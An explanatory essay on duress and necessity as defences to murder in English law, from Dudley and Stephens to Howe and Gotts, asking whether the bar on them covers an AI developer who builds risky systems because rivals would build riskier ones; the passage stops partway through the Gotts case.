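# Duress and necessity as defences to killing, and whether the bar on them covers extinction risk

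## The defences, the bar and the developer's plea

Duress and necessity are criminal defences for people who broke the law because they saw no other way to avoid something terrible. A bank clerk who opens the vault with a gun at her head can plead duress, and a hiker who breaks into a locked cabin to survive a blizzard can plead necessity. In England, and in many countries whose law derives from England's, neither defence is available to someone charged with murder for killing an innocent person.

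Judges developed that rule for defendants who had killed, or tried to kill, particular people. Some AI developers now offer a similar plea for a very different kind of act. They accept that their work has some chance of killing everyone, but continue because they believe their rivals would create a greater risk. It is hard to say whether the rule covers them, partly because the judges who made it had nothing like this in mind.

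### How a criminal charge works

The prosecution in a serious criminal case normally has to prove both an act and a state of mind. For murder in England, the act is unlawfully causing another person's death, and the state of mind is an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury. A driver who kills a cyclist through carelessness has done the act without the state of mind, so he is not guilty of murder, though he may be guilty of a lesser offence that requires less fault.

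A defence such as duress comes in after that. The defendant accepts that he did the act and knew what he was doing, but gives a reason why the court should acquit him anyway. Under *Defences* (2018), the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, he only needs to raise enough evidence for the jury to consider the defence. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was not acting under duress. This would be a large advantage for a defendant who pleads a danger that nobody can measure, provided that the defence is open to her at all.

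### The defences

Duress by threats applies where another person threatened death or serious injury unless the defendant committed the crime. Suppose a gang threatens to shoot a courier's daughter unless he carries drugs through an airport tonight. The jury asks whether he had good cause to fear death or serious injury, given what he reasonably believed the gang had said or done. It also asks whether a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing his characteristics, would have responded in the same way. The gang must have demanded the crime itself. In *R v Cole*, an example given by the Crown Prosecution Service, a loan shark threatened a man with violence unless he repaid a debt, and the man robbed several building societies to get the money. The Court of Appeal refused him the defence because the lender had never told him to rob anyone.

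Duress of circumstances is the same defence where the danger comes from the situation and nobody has ordered the crime. A disqualified driver who drives his passengers away from a wildfire could plead it. In *R v Conway* the Court of Appeal allowed it on a charge of reckless driving, so long as the driver acted to avoid death or serious harm to himself or someone else.

Necessity is the defence that breaking the law was the only way to avoid a greater harm, as when a farmer knocks down his neighbour's barn to stop a fire from reaching the village. English courts have often used a definition from the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, which sets three conditions. The defendant must have acted only to avoid an "inevitable and irreparable evil" to himself or to others whom he was bound to protect, done no more than was reasonably necessary, and caused harm that was not disproportionate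 to the harm he avoided.

Lord Woolf observed in *R v Shayler* that the English courts had largely ignored or blurred the distinction between duress of circumstances and necessity, and he thought they were right to. It still helps to separate them here, because the jury in a duress case considers how an ordinary person would have responded to the pressure, while necessity depends on comparing harms.

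### Justification and excuse

Lawyers sort defences into justifications and excuses. A defendant who pleads a justification claims that the act was right, or at least permitted, in the circumstances. A woman who hits a man to stop him from strangling her has done nothing wrong. A defendant who pleads an excuse accepts that the act was wrong but denies that he should be blamed for it. The courier did wrong in carrying the drugs, and the jury acquits him because a reasonable person in his place would have carried them too. Monaghan's student textbook *Criminal Law Directions* (2022) classes self-defence as a justification and duress as an excuse. Writers usually treat necessity as a justification, although Stephen wrote of excusing the act.

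The label matters in practice because an excuse covers only the person who was under pressure. This fits another rule in the Crown Prosecution Service guidance, that someone who helps with the crime without being threatened can be guilty of the full offence even if the main offender has the defence of duress. If the courier's cousin drove him to the airport for a fee, the cousin cannot rely on the courier's excuse.

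An AI developer would presumably want a justification, because she claims to have chosen the safer of two courses. An excuse based on a failure of nerve would understate that claim. A justification would also help her engineers more, since without it each of them would need their own excuse.

### The bar

The bar is the rule that duress and necessity are no defence to murder, even for a defendant who would have died had they refused to kill. English courts established it for necessity in *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884) and for duress in *R v Howe* (1987).

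The bar on duress also covers attempted murder and helping a murderer but, oddly, not conspiracy to murder. A man who agrees to a killing under threat therefore has a defence to conspiracy, but not to attempted murder if he goes on to try it. Because the defence depends so heavily on which offence is charged, the bar is awkward to apply to a person who has only risked killing someone.

### The developer's plea

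Suppose a developer runs an AI company in a world of 8.2 billion people. Going ahead with her next system carries a 1% extinction risk, meaning a 1% chance that it leads to the death of every human being. If she stops, a less careful rival will build a similar system with a 3% extinction risk. She goes ahead, and the state prosecutes her. The developer's plea is her answer that stopping would have been worse for everyone.

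The sums behind it are simple. Multiplying the risk by the population gives 82 million expected deaths if she proceeds and 246 million if she stops, a difference of 164 million. (These are averages. In the actual event either nobody dies or everybody does.)

They do depend on her system keeping the rival's out. If both companies go ahead, and neither disaster makes the other more or less likely, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.99 × 0.97), or 3.97%, which is higher than the 3% risk if she had stopped. More generally, let *q* be the probability that her going ahead keeps the rival out. The total risk is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.03 × (1 − *q*), which is below 3% only when *q* is more than about a third. The example assumes that *q* is 1, but a real developer would have to argue about its value, and her plea would probably be weakest there.

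The 1% and the 3% are for illustration only, and nobody has a good way of measuring the real figures. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, was asked about this in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reported that he cited a 25% estimate from the economist Daron Acemoglu, which he took to be a best guess, and said the numbers from several leading researchers and company heads were in the same range. He thought humanity would accept a risk closer to 1 in 100 million per year. If the developer's 1% all fell within one year, it would be a million times that.

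Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a set probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). That seems right, but this doesn't defeat the plea, since the developer's extra care is supposed to make the difference between a 1% risk and a 3% risk.

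### People who argue this way

In a November 2025 post, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was leaving the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic after about seven years, much of it spent on AI risk. He put the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future at 10% or more, and he thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic would play an important role in such a disaster. He did not think the medical and economic benefits currently justified the risk of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The only viable justifications he could see relied on the possibility that someone else would build it instead.

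Carlsmith hedged this heavily. He thought that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone, that people can abuse the argument from rivals, and that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race alone. He also did not claim that anything had forced him to join. But his argument has the same structure as the developer's, in that the act would be indefensible if nobody else were going to do it.

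Anthropic makes a corporate version of this plea in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was blunter. He is quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But the company also wrote in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", though it looked likely enough to prepare for. That admission would matter a good deal to a criminal court, since duress requires a danger that is already pressing.

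Sometimes the feared rival is a foreign state. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that holding back from AI altogether would either deprive humanity of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, though he also called building too fast reckless. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down unilaterally would give China the lead.

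Russell testified on 2 December 2025 that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had expressed concerns very similar to his own. PC Gamer quotes Russell describing the concern as "that they were in a race that they couldn't pull out of". The testimony became public during the trial in 2026. It is second-hand evidence of how Hassabis sees his own position, and Russell was an expert witness for one side, at a rate of $5,000 an hour according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). On the stand, he described the struggle over AI as "winner take all" and as itself a threat to humanity.

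In a February 2026 interview (*AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, The Straits Times), Russell said he believed each of the main chief executives wanted to disarm but could not do so alone, because investors would fire them. That may well be true, but it would not support a plea of duress, because every English authority that recognises the defence involves a threat of death or serious injury, and dismissal is neither. The developer therefore has to rest her case on the rival's 3%.

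No court appears to have ruled on a plea like the developer's. The Musk trial was a civil dispute about OpenAI's charitable mission, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". She also pointed out, while the jury was out of the room, that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described.

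### What to grant the developer

A real developer's plea would probably fail even without the bar. For duress, the defendant must reasonably expect the threatened harm to follow immediately or almost immediately, and must have had no reasonable chance to escape it. In *R v Batchelor* the defendant could have gone to the police at any time over two and a half years, and the Court of Appeal held that the trial judge had rightly kept duress from the jury. AI developers have had years to ask governments to stop all of them at once. English courts also refuse the defence to people who joined criminals and ought to have foreseen the pressure. Although an AI company is not a criminal gang, a prosecutor would certainly point out that the developer chose to enter the race.

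We assume in her favour that the rival will start tonight, that no government can act in time, and that only her own system will keep the rival's out. We also assume that she did not bring the danger on herself and that a person of reasonable firmness would do as she does. She is one of the 8.2 billion people whose lives are at stake. These assumptions are generous, but without them her plea would fail on the facts, and the judge would never need to decide whether the bar applies.

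On those terms the judge would have to answer the following questions, roughly in this order:

1. What did the English courts actually decide about necessity, and then about duress, when they created the bar?
2. Which country's law applies? The bar is absolute in some legal systems, partial in others and absent from the rest.
3. What offence has she committed? If the disaster happens there will be no court to try her, so any judge who hears the case will face a defendant whose system has not killed everyone.
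4. Do the reasons for the bar hold for an act that has a 99% chance of causing no extinction?
5. Does it matter that the 1% falls on everyone together, when it might have fallen on each person separately?
6. Does it matter that the people she endangers are also the people she means to save?
7. If the bar does not apply, is the rival's 3% a good enough reason for her to run the 1%?

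## Read the rule on necessity: Dudley and Stephens

The bar on necessity comes from the judgment in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*. Lord Coleridge gave it for a court of five judges on 9 December 1884. Two shipwrecked sailors had killed a cabin boy and eaten him. Lawyers and philosophers often cite the case for more than it decided, partly because the story is much easier to remember than the reasoning.

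### The *Mignonette*

The *Mignonette* was a small English yacht on its way from Southampton to Sydney with a crew of four: Captain Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens, Edmund Brooks, and Richard Parker, who was seventeen. On 5 July 1884 a storm sank it about 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. The crew escaped in an open boat with two one-pound tins of turnips and no water. According to the jury's findings in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, they caught a small turtle on the fourth day and finished it on the twelfth. They then ate nothing for eight days, and drank only the rain they caught in their oilskin capes.

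On the eighteenth day Dudley and Stephens suggested to Brooks that someone should die to save the rest. They seem to have meant Parker, whom nobody consulted, and Brooks would not agree. On 24 July Dudley proposed drawing lots. Brooks refused again, and nobody put the idea to Parker. Dudley and Stephens then talked about their families and said it would be better to kill the boy. The next day, with no ship in sight, Dudley told Brooks to go and sleep and made signs that they had better kill Parker. Stephens agreed and Brooks did not. Parker was lying in the bottom of the boat, helpless from hunger and from drinking seawater. Dudley said a prayer, told him that his time had come, and put a knife into his throat. All three men, including Brooks, fed on the body until a passing ship picked them up on the fourth day after the killing.

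They made no secret of the killing when they reached Falmouth. The Crown charged Dudley and Stephens with murder and called Brooks as a witness. At the trial in Exeter the jury gave a special verdict, which lists the facts and leaves the question of guilt to the judges. The jurors found that the men would probably have starved within the four days if they had not eaten Parker, and that Parker was likely to have died before them. They found that at the time of the killing the men had no reasonable prospect of relief, and no appreciable chance of saving life except by killing someone. But they found that, if anyone had to die, there was no greater necessity for killing Parker than for killing any of the men.

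The judges held unanimously that this was murder and passed the death sentence, which the Crown commuted to six months' imprisonment. Coleridge had written that where the law seemed too severe, judges should leave mercy to the Sovereign. He also admitted that judges often had to set "standards we cannot reach ourselves".

### Looking for a precedent

Dudley's counsel argued that the old legal writers allowed a man to kill to save his own life. Coleridge went through them one at a time and concluded that nearly all of them used "necessity" to mean self-defence against an attacker. Sir Matthew Hale, the writer he respected most, had considered a similar case, in which an attacker will spare a man only if he kills an innocent bystander. Hale wrote that the man "ought rather to die himself than kill an innocent".

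The one real authority on the other side was Francis Bacon, who thought a shipwrecked man was justified in saving himself by pushing another man off a plank the other had reached first, even though the other man drowned. Coleridge replied that Bacon had cited no authority for this, and that it was not the law if Bacon meant that a man may save his life by killing "an innocent and unoffending neighbour". Coleridge added that there were many conceivable situations in which Bacon might be right, but he named none, so it is hard to know how much he meant to concede.

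Coleridge found no decided case supporting the defence that he thought worth following. Counsel had cited one about seven English sailors in the Caribbean around 1641, but the source was a medical treatise published in Amsterdam, and Coleridge called the case "as unsatisfactory as possible". He was therefore free to decide the point on principle.

### Coleridge's four reasons

He did not number his reasons, and they come in a rush of rhetorical questions and naval examples, but there are four of them:

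1. There is no measure for comparing the value of lives.
2. The person who profits from the killing would be the judge of whether it was necessary.
3. A person may have a duty to die, so he cannot assume that he is entitled to save himself by killing.
4. The plea would spread to other crimes, including ones with much worse motives.

Coleridge's first reason was that there is no measure for comparing the value of lives. He asked whether it was to be "strength, or intellect, or what?" Dudley and Stephens had no good answer. They had mentioned their families, but the jury found no greater necessity for killing Parker than for killing any of the others in the boat.

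However, they could argue, without ranking anybody, that one death is better than four. Let *a* be the chance that a ship arrives in time to save all four without a killing, and let *b* be the chance that one arrives later, when only men who have eaten are still alive. If they kill nobody, the average number of survivors is 4*a*. If they kill one person, it is 3(*a* + *b*), which is larger whenever *b* is more than a third of *a*. For example, if *a* is 10% and *b* is 20%, killing gives 0.9 survivors on average and not killing gives 0.4. Every life has the same weight in this calculation, so reason 1 does not defeat the argument.

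Coleridge avoided the calculation by leaving *b* out. He wrote that a ship might have come the next day or never, and that either way killing Parker would have been "an unnecessary and profitless act". This seems to be a plain mistake, because the ship came on the fourth day, by which time, on the jury's findings, the men would probably have starved if they had not eaten him.

Both sides can use the jury's finding that Parker was likely to die first. It means the killing probably cut his life only a little short, but it also suggests that the men could have waited for him to die and then eaten his body, which would not have been murder. This is hard to reconcile with the jury's other finding, that there was no appreciable chance of saving life without a killing. The jury did not say how much longer Parker had. Perhaps the men would not have lasted long enough, or needed blood to drink while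 he was still alive.

Coleridge considered the killing from Parker's side. The men had killed him "upon the chance" of saving themselves, and with the certainty of taking away any chance he himself had of surviving, however small.

**The second reason is that the person who judges the necessity also profits from it.** This reason fits the facts best. Dudley and Stephens decided that somebody had to die, and they chose the boy rather than one of themselves. He was, in Coleridge's words, "the weakest, the youngest, the most unresisting". They overrode the one man who objected and never asked the boy.

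A court can, however, check the decision afterwards, as it does when someone claims self-defence. The Exeter jury did this and accepted most of what the men had claimed about their situation. But a later check does nothing for the victim, and it may be unreliable, since the only witnesses to what happened in the boat were the three survivors, all of whom had eaten from the body. Reason 2 is therefore a strong ground for suspicion, but less clearly a ground for refusing to hear the plea at all.

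Coleridge's third reason was that preserving one's own life is usually a duty, but sometimes the highest duty is to give it up. He mentioned the captain's duty to his crew, the crew's duty to passengers, and the soldiers on the *Birkenhead*, a troopship that sank off South Africa in 1852, who stood back while the women and children took to the boats.

These examples show that nobody has an unlimited right to save himself, but they do not fully support Coleridge's conclusion. The soldiers on the *Birkenhead* died so that others could live. If Dudley and Stephens had held back, Parker would probably have died anyway and they would have died too. Coleridge needs a constraint, meaning a moral rule against doing something, such as killing an innocent person, even to bring about a better result. Hale states one in his sentence about the bystander, and the naval examples make it sound nobler without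 proving it.

The philosopher David Brink (2006), answering a reader's question about lifeboats, drew the same distinction between trying to promote the value of life and honouring it on every occasion. Promoting it seems to mean sacrificing one person to save several, while honouring it seems to mean sacrificing no one against her will, even if fewer people survive, or none. Coleridge clearly thought the law should honour life. A reader who thinks it should promote life will find reason 3 unconvincing, and probably nothing in the judgment would change his mind. The judgment has still been influential, and the House of Lords relied on it a century later when it held in *R v Howe* that duress is no defence to murder.

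**The fourth reason is that the principle could spread to other crimes.** Coleridge warned that it could become "the legal cloak for unbridled passion and atrocious crime". He did not accuse Dudley and Stephens of this, so his worry was about future defendants.

Another of the judges, Grove, supplied a better version of the objection. It came too late for the judgment, but Coleridge added it as a note. If two men may kill Parker to stay alive, and no ship comes, then two of the three survivors may kill the third. The stronger of the last two may then kill the weaker. Three people would have been killed lawfully to give the fourth a chance. This could have happened on the *Mignonette*, because one body had kept three men going for only four days. It would not happen with Bacon's plank, where a single death ends the danger, so whether the objection applies depends on the kind of emergency.

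A court could also limit the defence's spread by setting strict conditions. *Homicide by Necessity* (Cohan, 2006) lists the conditions American courts apply to necessity in general: the defendant chose the lesser evil, the harm was imminent, he reasonably expected his act to prevent it, he had no legal alternative, the legislature had not ruled out the defence, and he had not carelessly created the situation. Most of the atrocious crimes Coleridge had in mind would fail at least one of these conditions.

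Cohan also doubted whether the bar deters anyone in a real emergency. A man who will starve if he obeys the law has little reason to fear a later trial. That seems right for castaways, although deterrence might work better on people who have time to take legal advice.

### The *William Brown* and drawing lots

An American court had taken a different view forty years earlier. Quimbee's case brief, *United States v. Holmes*, describes how the *William Brown* left Liverpool for Philadelphia in 1841 with 17 crew and 65 passengers, and hit an iceberg about 250 miles from Newfoundland. The captain, eight of the crew and one passenger got into the small jolly boat. The first mate took the rest of the crew and 32 passengers in the long-boat, which was badly overloaded and leaking. The following night the crew threw more than a dozen passengers into the sea. One of the sailors, Alexander Holmes, later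 stood trial in Philadelphia for the manslaughter of one of those passengers, a man called Askin. Manslaughter is unlawful killing without the malice required for murder.

Justice Baldwin, in *United States v. Holmes* (1842), told the jury that necessity could justify killing an innocent person. If two people who owe each other nothing end up where only one can survive, neither commits a crime by saving himself. Two sailors could therefore fight over Bacon's plank, which can save only one of them. But the peril had to be "instant, overwhelming", and the defence was not open to a killer who had a duty to put the victim's safety first. Sailors owed passengers that duty. Enough sailors had to stay aboard to work the boat, but any others had no right to sacrifice a passenger to save themselves.

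Baldwin wanted people in an equal position to draw lots whenever there was time. He said all writers agreed on this for a crew that had run out of food on a ship in no danger of sinking. Drawing lots was also the sailors' own custom. A whale sank the American whaleship *Essex* in November 1820. The following February, the starving men in one of its boats drew lots and shot the loser, Owen Coffin, who had turned down the captain's offer to take his place.

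Holmes's lawyers argued that drawing lots was absurd in a sinking boat at midnight. They also said the crew's method was kinder than lots, because it kept husbands and wives together and spared all the women. Baldwin answered that the danger had been obvious since the morning, when the mate and the captain had discussed drawing lots. The jury took about 16 hours to convict, and recommended mercy. Holmes got six months' hard labour and a $20 fine.

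Baldwin's rules would not have saved Dudley and Stephens, because Parker never had his equal chance. But they might well have been acquitted if they had held a draw and Parker had lost it. A draw would have changed a good deal. Each of the four would have had a 25% chance of being killed and a 75% chance of being fed, when the alternative for all of them was probably starvation. Nobody would have died for being the youngest or the weakest. It would also have gone some way to meet reasons 1 and 2, since a lottery does not rank anyone's life, and those who decide to hold it take the same risk as everyone else. (They still get to decide that it is time to hold one.)

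The loser could reasonably make a different complaint, that nobody had the right to hold the lottery. The fairness of the choice may comfort him a little, but he has done nothing wrong, he threatens nobody, and the others are about to kill him. His agreement to the lottery might answer the complaint, but Brooks had refused to take part, and Cohan notes that consent is no defence to intentional homicide under the common law. Cohan also asks whether the loser could fight back in self-defence. Baldwin answered that the others could use force to make him submit. This follows from his view that the killing is justified, but many people will doubt that view because it allows force against an innocent man. Brink claimed only that a fair method makes the sacrifice "less objectionable", which seems about right.

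Coleridge agreed that Holmes was guilty but called the reasoning "somewhat strange", because he understood it to require those on board to vote on the victim by ballot. He had the case second-hand, from a digest by Stephen, the judge whose definition of necessity English courts still use. Baldwin had actually called for lots, and had put the sailors' duty to their passengers first. Coleridge never had to decide whether a fair draw would have helped Dudley, because there wasn't one, but his third reason suggests that it would not.

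Benjamin Cardozo, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, rejected lotteries more openly. In *Law and Literature and Other Essays and Addresses* (1931), he wrote that there was "no rule of human jettison" for people caught in a common disaster. People could give up their own lives for the others, and he expected that some would. If too few did, everyone had to stay in the boat and take their chances. He asked who could choose the victims at such a moment, and who could know that a rescue ship was not about to come out of the fog. A lottery would settle the first question but would not establish whether anyone needed to die.

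### What the case did not decide

According to the law reporter's summary at the head of *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, a man who kills another to eat him is guilty of murder, even if he reasonably believes that this is his only chance of staying alive. This is much narrower than abolishing necessity as a defence to any crime, which is how readers sometimes understand the case. Coleridge quoted the commissioners who had recently drafted a criminal code for England. They had refused to say either that necessity was always a justification or that it was never a defence, and he did not think his judgment conflicted with their view.

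He is partly to blame for the confusion. To show how strict the old law was, he quoted Hale's view that a starving man who steals food is still a thief, and asked what Hale would have said about murder. But he was arguing about killing, and nobody in the case was charged with theft. Cohan reports that necessity is now available in principle as a defence to almost every crime, even treason, except intentional homicide. Some modern theorists want to remove that exception too, and Lyons (2013) identifies the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws for American states, as the most notable challenge to it.

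The judgment is also limited by its facts. Coleridge set war aside and dealt only with "private homicide". The defendants had killed to save themselves, and he did not consider an outsider choosing between other people's lives. The Court of Appeal used that gap in *Re A* (2000), when it allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins knowing that one would die.

The most important difference between Dudley's case and the developer's is that Dudley meant to kill Parker and was certain to succeed. Coleridge described the act as a deliberate killing, and contrasted the certainty of the boy's death with the mere chance that the men would live. The developer doesn't want anyone to die, and by her figures her system has a 99% chance of not killing everyone. A prosecutor could still argue that Coleridge's reasons apply to her, but not that the case has already decided the point.

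At least one court has let the jury consider necessity where someone killed by taking a risk. Cohan cites *People v. Maher*, a 1992 New York case. After a minor collision, the other driver became aggressive and reached into the back of his car. Maher thought he was going for a weapon, drove off at speed, and hit and killed a pedestrian. New York's highest court held that the jury should have been allowed to consider whether the emergency justified his speeding. The pedestrian was as innocent as Parker, but Maher had not set out to kill him.

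## Read the rule on duress: from Lynch to Howe and Gotts

Hale was writing about an attacker's threats when he said a man "ought rather to die himself", although Coleridge relied on the sentence in a case about hunger. For a long time it hardly mattered whether Hale was right, because almost nobody pleaded duress. As the House of Lords recalled in *R v Gotts* (1992), Stephen wrote in 1883 that in nearly thirty years as a barrister and judge he had never known anyone but married women plead compulsion. He could find only two reported cases about threats, one involving a man who joined the rebel army in 1745 on pain of death and the other involving people whom rioters had forced to help break threshing machines.

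The question reached the House of Lords, then the highest court for England and Northern Ireland, in 1975. The judges allowed the defence of duress to a man who had been threatened into helping murderers. The House overruled that decision in 1987, and in 1992 it extended the bar to attempted murder.

### Lynch and Abbott

Members of the IRA made a man called Lynch drive them to the place where they killed a policeman, and then drive them away. He said he was certain that they would have killed him if he had refused. The trial judge would not let the jury consider duress, and the Northern Ireland appeal court agreed by two to one. In *Director of Public Prosecutions for Northern Ireland v Lynch* (1975), the House of Lords disagreed by three to two. According to a consultation paper on duress and necessity by Ireland's Law Reform Commission (2006), Lord Wilberforce, one of the majority, thought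 that a helper may be less to blame than the killer, though not necessarily. Duress might therefore excuse the driver even if it could never excuse the gunman.

Lord Simon dissented, fearing a "charter for terrorists". He thought the law had to draw a line somewhere, and that a line between murder and lesser crimes was no more arbitrary than one between killers and their helpers. He wanted duress to reduce murder to manslaughter, but thought only Parliament could make that change. The majority ordered a retrial, at which the jury rejected Lynch's plea, according to Milgate's *Duress and the Criminal Law* (1988).

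The next year the Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, refused to extend the defence any further. In *Abbott v The Queen* (1976) the defendant had held a woman while someone else stabbed her, then helped bury her alive. The majority ruled that a person who takes an active part in the killing itself cannot plead duress. Lord Salmon wrote that judges had no power to invent a defence to murder that contradicted hundreds of years of doctrine.

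Lords Wilberforce and Edmund-Davies, both in the majority in *Lynch*, dissented. They complained that nobody had explained why an absolute rule made for "sounder law and better ethics". They also gave the example of a man who tries to kill under threat but only wounds his victim. As they understood the law, he could plead duress to attempted murder, but would lose the plea if the victim later died.

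After these two cases, duress was a defence for a driver who helped with a killing but not for the person who killed. This distinction can be unfair, because the driver may know the whole plan while the killer may be a terrified teenager.

### Howe

*R v Howe* showed how badly the distinction could work. e-lawresources' student summary, *R v Howe & Bannister*, gives the facts. Murray, 35, gave orders to Howe and Bailey, both 19, and Bannister, 20. On the first night he drove them to a public lavatory with a 17-year-old boy called Elgar, who was tortured there. Howe and Bannister kicked and punched Elgar under threat of the same treatment, and Bailey strangled him. The next night, in the same place, Howe and Bannister strangled a 19-year-old called Pollitt on Murray's orders.

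The trial judge followed *Lynch* and *Abbott*. He let the jury consider duress for Elgar's murder, where Howe and Bannister had only helped, but not for Pollitt's, where they had killed him themselves. Milgate thought that in such a case the distinction had nothing to do with moral culpability.

In *R v Howe* (1987), all five judges in the House of Lords held that duress was no defence to either murder. They overruled *Lynch*, using a power the House had given itself in 1966 to depart from its own decisions. Lord Hailsham treated duress as the kind of necessity that comes from wrongful threats. He called separating the two "a distinction without a relevant difference", and concluded that the bar in *Dudley and Stephens* covered both. Hailsham saw some merit in treating helpers more leniently than killers, but Lord Griffiths found no "fair and certain basis" for separating them.

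Lord Brandon agreed reluctantly, because he thought only Parliament should change the law. He found it illogical, and probably unjust, that duress should be a complete defence to every lesser crime but not even a partial defence to murder.

The judges put a lot of weight on the long tradition behind the bar. Walters (1988), in *Murder under duress and judicial decision-making in the House of Lords*, quoted a reply from the minority in *Abbott*: modern courts already allowed duress for many crimes from which the same old writers had withheld it. Hale, for example, had refused it for robbery. Tradition alone therefore cannot explain why the bar should survive for murder. The judges also gave four reasons that do not depend on tradition, which can follow on from Coleridge's four:

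5. An innocent person's life is worth at least as much as the defendant's.
6. The law can expect ordinary people to be heroes.
7. Terrorists and gangs could exploit the defence.
8. Officials can show mercy to deserving defendants through the sentence or early release.

**Reason 5 is about the value of lives.** Lord Hailsham argued that a reasonable man under threat can see that an innocent stranger's life counts for no less than his own, or than the life of somebody he loves. The man therefore cannot claim that killing is the lesser evil.

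This argument works when there is one life on each side. But suppose a gang will shoot a man's three children unless he kills one stranger. If every life has the same value, killing the stranger leaves two more people alive, so Hailsham's premise helps the defendant. The Law Reform Commission reasons that if a killer who saves lives overall has done the right thing, he should have a complete defence, and the court should acquit him because he chose the lesser evil, not merely because he was under pressure.

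Hailsham could have given another answer, because he also rejected as "morally disreputable" the principle that the end justifies the means. That constraint would apply just as much if the gang threatened three hundred children, but it has nothing to do with whose life is worth more. Reason 5 also fits badly with reason 1, since Coleridge said nobody can measure the value of lives and Hailsham seems to be measuring them.

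Lord Mackay put the constraint more clearly when he said it seemed repugnant to him that the law should recognise in anyone a right to choose that one innocent person should die rather than another. His critics could reply that an acquittal for duress does not recognise such a right. Duress is usually an excuse, so a jury can acquit a father who killed a stranger to save his daughter and still think he did wrong. Walters devoted part of the article to the judges' "continuing confusion between justification and excuse". This seems to be the best criticism of reason 5, because even if the stranger's life is worth exactly as much as the daughter's, that does not settle whether the father deserves punishment.

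In his sixth reason, Lord Hailsham replied to people who thought the bar was too demanding. He refused to accept that an ordinary man of reasonable fortitude is incapable of heroism when asked to take an innocent life. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, answered in 1993 that it was "not only futile, but also wrong" for the criminal law to require heroism. It thought heroism deserved great credit, but that people should not be punished for falling short of it.

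Hailsham was surely right that some ordinary people turn out to be heroes, but the bar matters only to a defendant whose plea of duress would otherwise succeed. That plea succeeds only if a sober person of reasonable firmness might have done the same. A coward would be convicted even without the bar, so the only extra people it convicts are those who were as brave as the law normally requires.

Heroism is also a strange word for what the law requires when the threat is to somebody else. A man who refuses to kill when the gun is at his son's head gives up his son's life rather than his own. Walters quoted a 1937 article by Wechsler and Michael, who wrote that in such a case "even the path of heroism is obscure".

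The bar applies even to defendants whom hardly anyone would expect to be heroic. In 2007 the Court of Appeal applied it to a 13-year-old boy who said he had been too frightened to disobey his father. According to a summary of the decision by the LCCSA (2007), an association of London criminal solicitors, the court accepted that there might be grounds for criticising the rule but held that it applied however susceptible to duress a defendant might be.

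Stephen had a tougher argument for a strict rule, which did not depend on heroism. He wrote that criminal law already works by threats, and that it would be odd for the state to withdraw its threat as soon as a criminal made a competing one. He thought the law should be clearest when the temptation to commit a crime is strongest. The Law Commission doubted that this protects anyone in practice, since a person under threat probably does not know the rule and would probably not obey it if he did. Cohan makes much the same point about castaways, though it may be different when a threat leaves a man a week to think rather than a minute.

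The worry about terrorists in reason 7 was partly about timing, since the judges thought a "rising tide of violence and terrorism" made it a bad moment to relax the law. Stephen had also seen a more lasting problem a century earlier. If duress is a defence, the head of a gang can give his men immunity by threatening them.

A narrower rule can deal with much of this problem. Milgate pointed to two Court of Appeal decisions reported in 1987, *Sharp* and *Shepherd*, which exclude the defence for people who voluntarily join violent criminal gangs. Juries can also reject the plea, as the jury at Lynch's retrial did. The Law Commission added that an innocent person used by terrorists should not lose the defence because others may claim it falsely.

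It did concede that the defence is hard to disprove. In 1993 it proposed that defendants should have to prove duress, partly to make the defence more acceptable in murder cases. Reason 7 is a good argument for strict conditions, and perhaps for that change in the burden of proof, but it does not clearly require a rule that also convicts people who meet every condition.

Reason 8 answers the objection that the bar would sometimes produce hard cases. The judges accepted that it would, but expected officials to deal with those cases. Prosecutors could decide not to charge, and the Home Secretary and the Parole Board could take the threats into account when considering release. The trial judge can do little to help, because a life sentence for murder is mandatory, though Hailsham pointed out that a judge could decline to recommend a minimum term and would report to the Home Secretary.

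The Law Commission thought this was unsatisfactory and that the court should assess the defendant's claim properly at his trial. Walters also noticed that when Lord Griffiths gave examples of prosecutors showing leniency, he had in mind people who played a minimal part in the killing, which would not help the father who kills the stranger himself.

Reason 8 is also hard to reconcile with reasons 5 and 6. Lord Lowry argued in *Gotts* that if a crime is so odious that nothing can palliate it, the court should not reduce the punishment because of the threats. He was discussing crimes for which the judge is free to choose the sentence, but his argument also applies with some force to early release. Dudley and Stephens had their death sentences commuted to six months in prison, which suggests that few people thought of them as ordinary murderers.

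Several judges saw a possible compromise in which duress would reduce murder to manslaughter, as provocation did. Lord Bridge thought the law might sensibly have developed this way, but he considered it too late for judges to make the change. Milgate replied that judges had given provocation this effect themselves, without waiting for Parliament.

### Gotts

Benjamin Gotts was 17 when he stood trial in 1989 for attempting to murder his mother. He wanted to tell the jury that his father had threatened to shoot him unless he killed her. The trial judge ruled that duress was no defence to attempted murder, so Gotts changed his plea to guilty, and the judge put him on probation for three years. The House of Lords upheld the conviction by three votes to two.

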